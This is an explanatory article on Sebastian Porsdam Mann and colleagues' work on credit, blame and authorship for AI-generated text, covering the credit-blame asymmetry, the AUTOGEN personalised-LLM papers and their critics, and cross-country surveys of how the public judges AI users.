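# Sebastian Porsdam Mann on credit, blame and authorship for AI-generated work

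## Why using AI can cost a person credit without sparing them blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann is a bioethicist and legal scholar who studies what credit people deserve, and what they are responsible for, when they use AI-generated text. He studied philosophy, psychology and neuroscience at Cambridge, where he also earned a doctorate in neuroethics. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New postdoc at CeBIL* (2024), by early 2024 he had held research posts at Harvard, Copenhagen and Oxford, was finishing a second doctorate at Oxford in human rights law, and was interested in cognitive enhancement (improving the mind with drugs or devices). The InterAcademy Partnership's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann* lists him as an assistant professor at Copenhagen and a visiting associate professor at the National University of Singapore. He has co-written nearly all his work on AI, and several of his co-authors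 came to the subject from the ethics of enhancement.

### Responsibility gaps

A large language model (LLM), such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce text in response to instructions. When an AI system causes harm, there may be no one to blame, because the developers did not choose the particular output, the user may not have foreseen it, and blaming the software seems pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though some deny that such gaps exist and argue that ordinary moral and legal standards make whoever designed or controlled the system responsible. The usual examples were once medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that generative AI extends the problem to everyday tasks such as drafting messages, where people may start deferring to the software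 as if it were a colleague.

In May 2023, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a short comment by fourteen authors, including Porsdam Mann and Earp. They pointed out that LLMs raise the same puzzle about good results as about harmful ones. They call it a negative gap when it is unclear who, if anyone, deserves blame for what an LLM wrote, and a positive gap when it is unclear who, if anyone, deserves credit. They admit that sorting outputs into good and bad is a simplification, since one text can help some readers and hurt others.

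### The argument of 2023

On traditional theories of blame, which many legal standards follow, a person can deserve blame for a bad outcome she never intended if she was reckless (she knew of the risk and ran it anyway) or negligent (she did not take the care she should have taken). The conditions for credit are stricter. To deserve it for a good outcome, a person has to put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. Someone can get a competent page of text from an LLM without doing any of these things. She can still deserve blame if she uses the page carelessly, even though she did not write it.

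The result is a credit–blame asymmetry. John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway and one of the paper's fourteen authors, picked out the key sentence in a 2023 blog post with the same title as the paper: generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit", while the standards for blame stay the same.

The idea that using AI can reduce a person's credit without reducing their blame combines two claims. The first is that credit and blame have different conditions, which has always been true, with or without computers. A driver who glances at her phone and hits a cyclist deserves blame for a second's inattention, but she would not deserve praise if the same glance had ended safely. The second claim is that AI use widens this difference. It does not follow from the first, because it also requires that people contribute less effort or skill when they use AI than they would have without it, which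 is true of only some users.

It is also slightly imprecise to say that AI raises the bar for credit. If credit always required effort, talent or sacrifice, that requirement has not changed, but AI has made it easy to produce good work without meeting it. The bar rises only in the sense that a person who leaves the drafting to software has to contribute something else to earn credit for the result.

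### One prompt, two results

Suppose Ines, who edits a hiking club's newsletter, asks an LLM for a page on making stream water safe to drink. She types one sentence, skims the answer for half a minute and sends it to two hundred members. The page might be sound, and a member who follows it on a long walk stays well, or it might understate how long purification tablets take to work, and three members fall ill.

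Ines did the same thing both times. The members who fell ill can fairly complain that she passed on health advice without checking it. The member who stayed well can be glad of the page and thank her for sending it, but she doesn't deserve praise for researching it well.

Ines was careless in both versions. Arguably she deserves some criticism even when nobody falls ill and only luck keeps anyone from noticing. So the asymmetry is easier to defend as a claim about conduct than as a claim about outcomes. Skimming for half a minute is enough to expose her to blame, and a good outcome doesn't make it an accomplishment.

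Credit returns as she does more, though it matters a good deal what she does.

| What Ines does before sending | If the page is right | If the page is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one prompt and skims the answer | Little or no credit | Blame for carelessness |
| Spends an afternoon rewording prompts, checks nothing | Some credit for clarity and layout, none for accuracy | The same blame |
| Writes one prompt, then compares every figure with the tablet maker's leaflet | Credit for a reliable guide | Much less blame, perhaps none if the leaflet was wrong |
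| Writes one prompt, then reads the answer for two minutes as a trained water engineer | Credit for judgement that took years to acquire | Blame only if an engineer should have caught the error |

Working on the prompt restores a little credit but doesn't protect a person from blame, while checking the output restores credit and protects them. The engineer earns credit with almost no effort at the time, which is a problem for the view that credit depends only on effort.

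### Effort, praise and achievement

The 2023 comment takes its condition for credit from the enhancement debate, but the earlier work is more permissive. *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement* (Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt, 2019) sets out to refute the idea of "no pain, no praise". (Julian Savulescu is also the last of the comment's fourteen authors, and Carnegie Council's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann* names him among Porsdam Mann's doctoral supervisors.) In the paper's example, two men who hate training each run a marathon in 2 hours 58 minutes, but one takes a drug that makes training less of a burden. The question is whether he deserves less praise.

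Only, they answer, if the drug lowers the total cost to him and nothing makes up for it. Effort is one cost among several, alongside time, energy, wellbeing and lost opportunities, and a person can trade one for another. Years of earlier training count too, which is why an athlete who wins with apparent ease still deserves praise. Provided that someone acts voluntarily, Maslen and colleagues make praise a multiplicative function, which comes to roughly this:

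praise = (cost + strength of commitment) × value of the end

Because these factors are multiplied, a person earns little credit if any one of them is very low. Someone who devotes herself to counting blades of grass earns almost none, because the end has no value. Ines also earns little for her quick skim. Safe drinking water is a worthy end, but she has given up almost nothing and shown almost no commitment to achieving it.

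The formula agrees with the 2023 comment about the skim, but not about every case. Maslen and colleagues describe a researcher, John, who could develop a treatment for a deadly virus by doing every calculation by hand, or could use a tool that spares him most of the effort. They judge working by hand reckless, because it risks failure and hundreds of lives, and think John would deserve less praise for succeeding that way than with the tool. They also count what a person does with the resources she saves. If Ines spends her free afternoon marking dangerous river crossings on the club's map, she may deserve more praise overall than if she had written the water guide herself. On this account, a labour-saving tool reduces credit only when it lowers the net burden on its user without strengthening her commitment. The 2023 comment, which is about 2,400 words long, makes a general claim about generative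 AI that needs this qualification, but does not discuss it.

"Credit" can also mean several things. Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2020), in *The Ethics of Motivational Neuro-Doping in Sport*, separate whether an athlete deserves praise, whether she deserves the prize, and whether the performance deserves admiration. Outside sport, too, one of these can be deserved without the others. In 2023, as Big Think recounts, the artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of a Sony photography competition, then declined the award and disclosed that he had made the picture with generative AI. One can admire the image, and even praise Eldagsen for his skill with the software, and still agree that a prize for photography should go to someone else.

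The 2023 argument's other source is a paper on workplace automation, Danaher and Nyholm's *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020). It describes "achievement gaps", good outcomes that people reach with the help of machines but that no human can claim as an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm treat these as positive responsibility gaps. They argue that how much of an achievement something is depends on the value of what the person produced, whether she played a significant part in producing it that was not down to luck, how much her commitment demanded of her, and how freely she acted. A lottery winner had to buy a ticket to get his fortune, but nobody would say that he achieved it.

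Ines resembles the lottery winner. She caused the page to exist but contributed almost nothing to its being correct. This explains her missing credit better than her lack of effort does. It also covers Danaher and Nyholm's own exception, that an opera Mozart composed with little effort may be no less of an achievement. Mozart still contributed a great deal to the opera, and his contribution was not luck.

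Danaher and Nyholm think automation tends to reduce the value of the tasks left to people, the burden those people bear and their causal link to the product. Even people who supervise an AI can lose their claim to an achievement. The programmers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, built and oversaw it, but its winning moves surprised them, and Danaher and Nyholm do not hold them responsible for those moves in any meaningful sense. Danaher and Nyholm also consider the objection that new burdens replace the old ones. For example, an Uber driver no longer has to find customers or plan routes, but may have to drive longer hours to earn a decent wage. They answer that extra hours spent on a less valuable task do not restore the achievement.

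Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, objects that the claim rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, identifies one of them. The claim could mean either that automation may open some achievement gaps or that it may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. The first, weaker reading is enough to support the asymmetry between credit and blame, which concerns what one person deserves for one piece of work, but a pessimistic forecast about working life requires the stronger one.

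### Work, education and copyright

Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that LLMs may shift writers and analysts into supervising or maintaining systems that write what they used to write, more than replace them. Those workers would answer for the errors but deserve less credit for the successes. Klenk concludes that if this asymmetry is real, any increase in reliance on AI adds to a person's potential blame and reduces their potential praise.

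The argument about credit is clearest in education. An exam mark certifies what a student can do, so an examiner has no reason to award one for a good essay that took the student no skill. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors suggest holding more oral and in-person exams, some of which could allow AI, or shifting from grading outputs to focusing on how students learn. They are wary of monitoring students as they write, because of privacy concerns. They are also wary of software that claims to detect AI text, which in 2023 they considered too error-prone to use alone and likely to start an arms race. They want misconduct rules to leave room for good uses of AI, such as asking an LLM to criticise an essay plan or using its factual mistakes to teach verification.

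Intellectual property works similarly in their account. Whether a person gets protection for text she produced with an LLM depends on how much labour or creativity she contributed, and below some threshold the work has no author. That threshold is harder to identify when she has adapted the model herself, for instance by further training it on her own writing.

Legal authorship does not always match deserved credit. Under section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Some scholars welcome that approach because they regard skilled prompting as sufficient creative control. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues instead that the raw output of generative AI falls outside copyright altogether. On this view, a prompt is only a starting condition, and the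 same prompt can produce a picture nobody foresaw if the image generator starts from a different random number. Under the British rule, Ines could well be the legal author of a page for which she deserves hardly any credit, since a legal rule about who controls a text has purposes besides rewarding merit.

### Judgement in place of effort

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps she carries out herself. Her reasons should be able to form and change along the way, and she should weigh those changes instead of just following the software. The changes should affect what comes next, and she should be able to reject what the system offers and set a direction it did not suggest. Cao adds that someone identifiable must understand the AI's role well enough to answer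 for the key choices. Cao does not claim that meeting all these conditions is enough for authorship.

Cao gives the example of a user who asks an image generator for a cat in boots and gets one. Even if she regenerates it fifty times and picks a favourite, the system's default style may still have determined nearly everything that matters about the image, so her hours of effort are poor evidence of authorship.

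This is compatible with the 2023 argument, which required effort *or* talent *or* sacrifice, because good judgement can qualify as talent. But it does count against the cruder claim that AI users lose credit because their work was easy. On Cao's view, a person loses credit by handing over the judgement, but not necessarily by handing over the typing, which may even benefit someone with sharp observations and no technical training.

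Cao accepts the asymmetry and describes users as "losing on both sides", since they take full responsibility but share the credit with the system. Cao is describing how the public and institutions distribute credit, whereas Porsdam Mann and colleagues make a claim about what people deserve. A careful user might deserve full credit and not receive it, and surveys of public opinion can show only how much credit people are willing to give.

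### Where the missing credit goes

If Ines has not earned the credit for a good page, perhaps somebody else has. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, hold that a collective produces these outputs, and that credit should follow the nature and significance of each contribution. They ask whether the output would have been different without a given contributor, how precisely that contributor could steer it, how original the contribution was, how much time it took and how directly it shaped this particular output. If it did not shape the output very directly, they discount the other factors.

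On their scoring, a man who types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and picks one of four results has a weaker claim to credit than the generator. An illustrator who starts from her own sketch and keeps correcting the image until it matches what she had in mind has a much stronger claim than the software. Developers have little claim, because they build a system that can make pictures but have no particular picture in mind. So the credit a casual user fails to earn does not simply pass to the company.

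Khosrowi and colleagues think some of the people whose work the system learned from have strong claims to credit, but newer evidence weakens many of these claims when individuals make them. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes "attribution decay", in which each example matters less to a particular output as a generative model learns from more data. The researchers, Dai and Gifford, illustrated this with a model that had learned from public-domain art by 744 artists. According to Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), they showed how one image would have looked had they excluded each artist in turn. If leaving out one artist changes almost nothing, that artist fails the test of making a difference, but if all 744 were left out, there would be no model. The group then has a claim that no member can make alone, which is a very clear example of a positive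 responsibility gap. The finding concerns images, and text may behave differently.

Khosrowi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the other half of the asymmetry, that using AI doesn't spare people blame. They find it implausible to hold someone responsible if he enters an innocent prompt and, to his surprise, gets images full of racist stereotypes. In this case blame shrinks with control, as credit does. Porsdam Mann and his 2023 co-authors can reply that they were writing about people who put generated text to use, and that the surprised user has done nothing wrong until he publishes the images. This reply is convincing for faults that anyone can see, but less so for errors that a reasonable check would have missed. The user should escape blame for those errors, which narrows the asymmetry.

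### Whether the software can judge its own text

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also relied on the premise that LLMs, which developers optimise for patterns in language and not for truth, cannot assess the quality of the information they use. This is no longer true of all LLMs. Early tools generated text from their training data. Creative Commons explains that current tools can retrieve documents and link individual claims to sources that a reader can open.

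The argument survives without the premise, but the likely credit and blame change. Negligence is a failure of reasonable care, and how much checking is reasonable depends on how often the tool goes wrong and how easily its user could find out. A more reliable model makes Ines's half-minute skim less negligent, while links to the sources make it harder to excuse her for not opening them when people's health is at stake. A better model also makes her less likely to earn credit, because it leaves her fewer mistakes to catch, and catching mistakes was one of her surest ways of earning it. Once a model checks figures better than she can, John's calculation tool becomes the closer comparison, and it may be careless for her to send out a guide she wrote herself without having the software check it.

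## A language model trained on the researchers' own papers

A personalised LLM, unlike the one that drafted Ines's page, has been further trained on one person's earlier writing, which may have taken decades to produce. If that person then uses the model to draft something new, she might argue that she did most of the work behind the draft before she typed the prompt.

### How fine-tuning works

During general training, an LLM predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the real continuation a little more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller, specialised collection of texts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe fine-tuning as exposing the last few layers of the model's network to the new material.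 The model keeps its general command of language, but its output picks up features of that material. Developers can give some documents more influence by training the model on them more times.

A simpler method is to put writing samples in the prompt without changing the model. *Towards a transparent and reproducible AI-assisted research paper writing* presents a tool that does this with passages from its author's doctoral dissertation.

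### The 2023 demonstration

In the 2023 paper *AUTOGEN*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on their own academic papers. They trained one model each on the papers of Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, and a fourth on all three men's papers combined. Each model drafted an introduction when given the title and abstract of a real or hypothetical paper.

The drafts varied more in quality than those from ordinary GPT-3, but many were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. The authors thought the models were more useful for writing prose than for generating ideas. Longer drafts tended to trail off. When the team later fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in the same way, its drafts followed the right format more consistently and were somewhat more coherent.

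The researchers judged the drafts themselves, and informally. Their judgements are enough to show that a small team could build such a model in 2023 from published papers and a commercial LLM, but they are weak evidence of how good personalised models are in general, because the researchers were assessing imitations of their own prose. Doing better than ordinary GPT-3 also doesn't show that personalisation made the difference, since any set of bioethics papers might have taught GPT-3 what an introduction looks like. A fairer comparison would be between Earp's model and one fine-tuned on an unrelated researcher's papers in the same field.

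The demonstration could not settle who deserves credit either, but the uneven quality of the drafts is relevant, because telling the excellent ones from the poor ones takes skill.

### Tests with blinded readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a controlled test of models fine-tuned on single authors, though with literary prose rather than academic papers. They hired 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes to produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three general LLMs received the same task and instructions, including twenty sample passages per author.

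The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to turn each description back into its passage. They left the passages that the human writers were emulating out of the training data. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

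| Readers and question | AI chosen, samples in prompt only | AI chosen, fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | about 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | about 57% | 70% |

(The figures in the middle column are conversions of the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.)

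The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the left-hand figures pool three models and 50 authors, while the right-hand ones come from GPT-4o alone and 30 authors, with one AI excerpt per author. But when the researchers compared results author by author, fine-tuning improved the AI's results on style for 29 of the 30 and on quality for 24. How much an author had written made little difference, although all 30 had books to train on, which a junior academic does not.

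The authors took no part, which is the most important fact here for credit. The researchers bought the books, and fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. A model can evidently be trained to reproduce a person's style in new text without that person doing anything.

In the experiment reported in *Comparison of Medical Research Abstracts Using LLM*, researchers gave chatbots ten abstracts that one senior surgeon had edited. Five experienced surgeons then graded and ranked new abstracts by two chatbots, junior residents and the senior surgeon, without knowing who or what had written them. According to a later review, *Large Language Models in Surgery*, the five surgeons could not reliably identify the AI abstracts and scored them about as highly as the human ones. But people had done the research, and a statistician had processed the data before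 ChatGPT received it, so the experiment tested only how well chatbots could write up findings.

### The digital-twin objection

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the AUTOGEN paper with a set of commentaries, including one by Sven Nyholm, who also wrote about achievement gaps with Danaher and co-wrote the fourteen-author credit–blame comment. In *Is Academic Enhancement Possible by Means of Generative AI-Based Digital Twins?*, Nyholm (2023) sets aside factual errors and imagines a fully competent AUTOGEN. He argues that it would resemble an academic clone, whose output is at best co-authored with the researcher and does not enhance the researcher's own work.

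He points out that other scholars wrote in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke while Kripke was alive, and nobody would say that this enhanced Kripke's work. He also imagines a severely impaired scholar who secretly relies on an AUTOGEN for everything she publishes. If other people kept running the model after her death, it would be odd to say that it was still enhancing her work, so it is hard to see why it would have been doing so while she was alive.

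In *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2024) reply that credit depends on what the researcher contributes. They favour co-creation, in which the researcher designs the prompts, develops the first outputs, edits them, checks the facts and remains responsible for the result. They say credit should be "in proportion to the quality and degree of co-creation involved". This is a large concession to Nyholm, because a researcher who publishes her model's drafts nearly unchanged would deserve little credit, however closely they resemble her work.

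The authors think it matters whose writing the model was trained on. They say it would be problematic for them to claim a text from a model trained on Nyholm's writing, but less so for Nyholm. They add that software cannot benefit from credit, so a user who takes all of it does not treat the model unfairly, whereas a laboratory head who took all the credit from junior colleagues would wrong them. But a user who cheats nobody hasn't necessarily earned the credit. It may equally well belong to no one, which would be a positive responsibility gap.

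Porsdam Mann and his co-authors had one of their AUTOGEN models write the reply's closing sentence, and they endorse it. By their own rule, they are fully responsible for that sentence but can take little credit for it.

### Whether past effort can earn credit for new text

Suppose Leila has written forty papers on organ donation and fine-tunes a model on them. She enters the title and abstract of a planned paper on kidney sales and gets a good introduction. The next day her colleague Marc, with her permission, enters the same title and abstract and gets much the same text. If Leila deserves credit for the first introduction because she wrote the forty papers, she deserves the same credit for the second, even though she did nothing that day. So credit for past effort goes to whoever wrote the training material, not to whoever uses the model. This is easy to miss with AUTOGEN, because the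 same people wrote the training papers and used the model.

Leila's claim is stronger than that of most people whose writing goes into an LLM. Removing her papers would probably change the introduction noticeably, unlike removing a single artist's work in Dai and Gifford's study. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that this is a matter of degree, because a model fine-tuned on only a few articles will mostly reproduce general patterns. Erler (2023), in *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, assumes that even a personalised model must have learned mostly from other people's writing to be any use for ideas.

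In a related proposal, Earp and colleagues want to fine-tune LLMs on the writings and records of patients who can no longer decide for themselves, to predict which treatment those patients would choose. Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the records show what a patient wanted, one can read them directly, and if they don't, the model at best relies on what people in general want. Much the same could be true in Leila's case. She has already had the credit for any distinction the introduction repeats from her old papers, and ought to cite herself for it. A point she never made in them may not come from her at all.

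The dilemma is less clear-cut for scholars, because a way of reasoning can apply to new questions. Earp and colleagues cite a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. Its answers to questions outside those texts convincingly resembled his own. If Leila's model does this well, she deserves credit for developing an approach worth imitating. But that credit seems to be for her body of work, not for an argument about kidney sales that she hasn't yet thought through.

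Maslen and colleagues count an athlete's years of training towards the praise she deserves for an easy win, but the athlete draws on that training when she runs. Leila draws on her own training if she reads the draft as an expert, rejects what is wrong and sees what is missing. Her past effort then earns her credit through her judgement, and it would earn her just as much if the draft came from an ordinary LLM. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly asks for enough human effort, commitment and originality to warrant praise when doctors train models on their own research. Members of the public give more credit to users of personalised models than to users of ordinary ones, but this evidence about attitudes doesn't show that they deserve it.

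### Meaning and endorsement

Ostertag, in *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023), objects to the text itself. On his view, words have meaning in the ordinary way only when they trace back to someone who intended to communicate something. An automatic email confirming receipt of a message meets this condition because a person set it up to say exactly that, but an LLM's output has no such history. Journal readers don't have time to check everything, so they trust that an author meant the text and tried to make it true and consistent. He warns that this trust leads them to miss falsehoods and contradictions in generated text.

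Porsdam Mann and colleagues dispute the theory of meaning, arguing that texts can have a literal meaning apart from anyone's intention. They note that courts interpret treaties partly by the ordinary sense of the words and by later practice, and that LLMs learn from the statements of people who did mean something. Their main argument is that a human editor who examines a generated text and affirms it takes responsibility for it and gives it her own communicative intent, even if she doesn't change a word.

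That last answer works if she has examined the draft, but a reader cannot tell that from the text. It also does more to show that she means what the text says than that she deserves credit for it. A person who signs a petition means what it says and can fairly be criticised for it, but she doesn't deserve praise for the wording. Similarly, if she affirms an unchanged draft, she is answerable for all of it but earns credit only for checking it.

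### Recycled ideas and uniform thinking

Resnik and Hosseini (2023), in *The Impact of AUTOGEN and Similar Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, worry that personalised models will make it easy to repackage old ideas. A model trained on a scholar's papers may also reproduce her biases, which are hard to spot when they lie in an ethical framework or a cultural assumption. The reply is that scholars reproduce their own biases when they write by hand, and that they can ask an LLM to look for them. This is fair, but a researcher is badly placed to notice an assumption that she and her model share, so she might do better to ask a model trained on somebody else's papers.

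In another commentary, Laacke and Gauckler doubted that LLMs could adequately summarise argumentative texts. Porsdam Mann and colleagues had Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, summarise that commentary, and printed the result in their reply. LLMs have since improved so much that this doubt now carries little weight.

Erler worries that researchers under pressure to publish may turn out more papers of barely publishable quality, and that journals may run short of reviewers. Researchers may also ask the same few LLMs what to write about and get similar answers. He suggests that personalisation could keep their prose distinctive but not their thinking. He opposes a ban, partly because nobody could reliably enforce one, and wants editors and hiring committees to insist on work that takes a substantial human contribution. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors agree in their reply, and add that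 academics could use the time they save to work a four-day week. Erler's argument suggests that few would, because anyone who did would be competing for jobs with colleagues who used the time to publish more.

Later evidence supports part of this. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a review, describes analyses of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts that suggest vocabulary has become more uniform since LLMs arrived, along with added strain on reviewers and editors. More uniform vocabulary does not show that thinking has become more uniform. A result that comes closer to what Erler feared is from *Practically Prompted*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's experiment with AI-written ethics posts, in which the model kept producing neat three-part frameworks without justifying them.

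Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, raise a problem for co-creation itself. They regard scientific writing as a form of thinking and not just a way to report it. A researcher who works out what she believes by drafting may skip the stage at which she would have had the idea if she instead edits a finished draft, however carefully.

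### Junior and impaired scholars

Some commentators were more hopeful. Porsdam Mann and colleagues had worried that personalised models would favour established academics, who have the most papers to train on. Zohny (2023), in *Reimagining Scholarship*, replies that junior scholars could catch up by fine-tuning models on their seniors' work. He also thinks that more uniform academic prose might be an improvement, because many academics write badly. Sumeeta Varma, drawing partly on personal experience, argues that LLMs could open academia to people whose impairments would otherwise keep them out, though some impairments make the software hard to use, and relying on it too much may erode the skills needed to use it.

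The reply welcomes both suggestions. An impaired scholar with few publications could start with a model trained on an adviser's papers, with permission, and add her own as she writes them. The reply goes further, arguing that fairness and inclusion favour letting impaired scholars claim credit for what their models produce, "even if the models carry out the lion's share of the work". Scholars without impairments would get credit only in proportion to their contribution.

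This exception is a policy about what institutions should recognise. It doesn't show that an impaired scholar has contributed more to a text than anyone else who did the same things. A university could reasonably count her papers towards a promotion because the alternative is to exclude her, without deciding how much praise each one merits. The policy is easiest to defend when the impairment affects her typing, speech or stamina but not her judgement, because she can still decide what to argue and reject a draft that gets the argument wrong. If she can no longer assess the text, as may be true of the scholar Nyholm imagines, she cannot vet it or answer for it, and co-creation requires both of everyone.

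## How the public assigns credit and blame for AI-assisted work

In July 2023, two months after the credit–blame comment appeared, Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and four other researchers began asking members of the public how much credit and blame an AI user deserves. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore.

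### The four-country experiment

Each participant read a short story about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin has produced the post with a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, with a personalised LLM trained on Robin's earlier writing, or without an LLM, using information from the internet. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants who read about a helpful post rated how much credit Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it), and those who read about a harmful post rated blame on the same scale.

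Robin behaves much as Ines did with her water guide. The version without an LLM shows how people judge the same carelessness on its own. The researchers preregistered two predictions: Robin would get more credit with a personalised LLM than with a standard one, and about the same blame with either. They did not preregister a prediction about using AI compared with not using it, although the 2023 argument depends on that comparison.

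| Change in average rating, in points | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard LLM compared with none | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | no data |
| Credit: personalised LLM compared with none | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | no data |
| Credit: personalised LLM compared with standard | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Blame: standard LLM compared with none | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
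| Blame: personalised LLM compared with none | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 | no data |
| Blame: personalised LLM compared with standard | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Singapore has no figures for "none" because a programming error showed those participants information about LLMs before they gave their ratings, and the researchers discarded their answers.)

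### Credit for the helpful post

Robin received less credit for using a standard LLM in all three countries that had a comparison group. In the US, the drop was almost one standard deviation, which psychologists count as a large effect. Some participants said they gave low ratings because of Robin's lack of effort, and others cited a lack of creativity. One American wrote that the LLM "did all of the work". These reasons match the 2023 comment's conditions for credit fairly well, though the researchers chose the remarks as illustrations and did not analyse them formally.

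Personalisation restored about three-quarters of the lost credit in Britain and America. In each of the three countries, Robin still got 4 to 7 points less credit for writing with the personalised LLM than for writing without an LLM. Earp and colleagues accurately describe the credit in these two cases as statistically indistinguishable, but averaging the differences across countries, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a shortfall of about 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. Nobody planned that calculation in advance, so it only suggests that a small penalty remains.

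Personalisation raised credit by 5.1 points in China. The increase was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 10 points, so they don't show that personalisation makes no difference there. They do suggest that it matters less in China than elsewhere. The researchers found that participants' experience with LLMs, interest in technology and worries about AI replacing people did not explain the national difference.

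It is less clear why personalisation earns people extra credit. Participants often said that the post came from Robin's own earlier work, and some seem to have misunderstood fine-tuning. One woman in China thought the post "was mainly composed of the author's own data", and one in Singapore contrasted Robin's LLM with one "statistically derived from the masses". Both participants overlooked how much a fine-tuned model still depends on other people's writing, so some of the extra credit may come from a mistake that a fuller explanation would correct.

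Another explanation comes from *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), a survey built around a prize competition in which some of the 432 participants made pictures with an image generator and others judged them. Participants were most likely to name two groups as authors and copyright holders: the people who used the generator and the artists whose work had trained it. Robin belongs to both groups when using a personalised LLM, and so might receive credit for both roles.

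The Robin experiment cannot separate these two sources of credit, because Robin always uses a model trained on Robin's own writing. A version in which Marc publishes a post generated by a model trained on Leila's writing would separate them. If participants gave Marc as little credit as they gave the user of a standard LLM, and gave the rest to Leila, that would support the view that past effort earns credit for whoever wrote the training text.

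### Blame for the harmful post

Blame did not fall significantly in any country. The only drop compared with using no AI was 3.1 points, in China with a standard LLM, and the data there rule out a fall of much more than 7. This is good evidence that people do not treat the software as much of an excuse. The wording of the scale makes the evidence stronger, because 100 meant "all of it" and participants who thought the LLM or its developer shared the blame could have given Robin a lower number.

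In Britain, blame rose by 11.4 points with a standard LLM and 13.2 with a personalised one, which the researchers had not expected. Earp and colleagues suggest that participants may have attributed a personalised LLM's harmful content to errors or biases in Robin's own past work. That could explain the second figure but not the first, because the standard LLM had no particular connection to Robin's writing. British participants may simply have thought it more reckless to publish AI text after a quick skim than to publish one's own text that way. That view would have been reasonable in 2023, when chatbots often invented facts.

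Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using a personalised LLM than a standard one. This difference was barely significant, and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology, so it deserves little weight.

Robin received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one in every version, including the one without AI. This gap is not direct proof of the credit–blame asymmetry. The researchers warn against comparing the two ratings, because 60 points of credit may not be the same amount as 60 points of blame. Comparisons within each scale are safer. When Robin used a standard LLM, credit fell but blame did not fall significantly, as one would expect from the 2023 argument whatever the starting levels of credit and blame.

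### Limits of the experiment

Robin is careless in every version, so the experiment shows how people judge a careless AI user compared with a careless writer, but not how they judge someone who checks every figure. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a Robin who spends an afternoon verifying the post, since checking made the largest difference to what Ines deserved.

All the results also come from one short scenario about a blog post of unspecified content. People might respond differently to a medical leaflet or a love letter.

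The researchers excluded 30% of the British participants, 28% of the Americans and 38% of the remaining Singaporeans, but only about 10% of the Chinese. Most of those excluded had failed a question testing whether they understood the instructions or the explanation of LLMs. Excluding people who misunderstood the task is reasonable, but it probably left a sample more attentive than the general public. If participants failed more often in one version of the story than in another, the groups that read each version may also have become less comparable. The uneven exclusion rates are another reason to be cautious about the differences between China and the other countries.

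Finally, the answers date from the first year of ChatGPT. By June 2026 almost half of American adults reported using AI chatbots. People who use them may judge Robin more leniently, or more harshly because they know better how little work a prompt takes.

### Credit for AI art

*Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026), by seven of the same researchers and three new ones, reports two studies with 774 British participants in total. Everyone judged the same paintings, but the researchers told some that an artist had made them by hand, others that the artist had used a standard image generator, and others that the generator had been personalised to the artist. Because the paintings were identical, any difference in the ratings had to come from the description.

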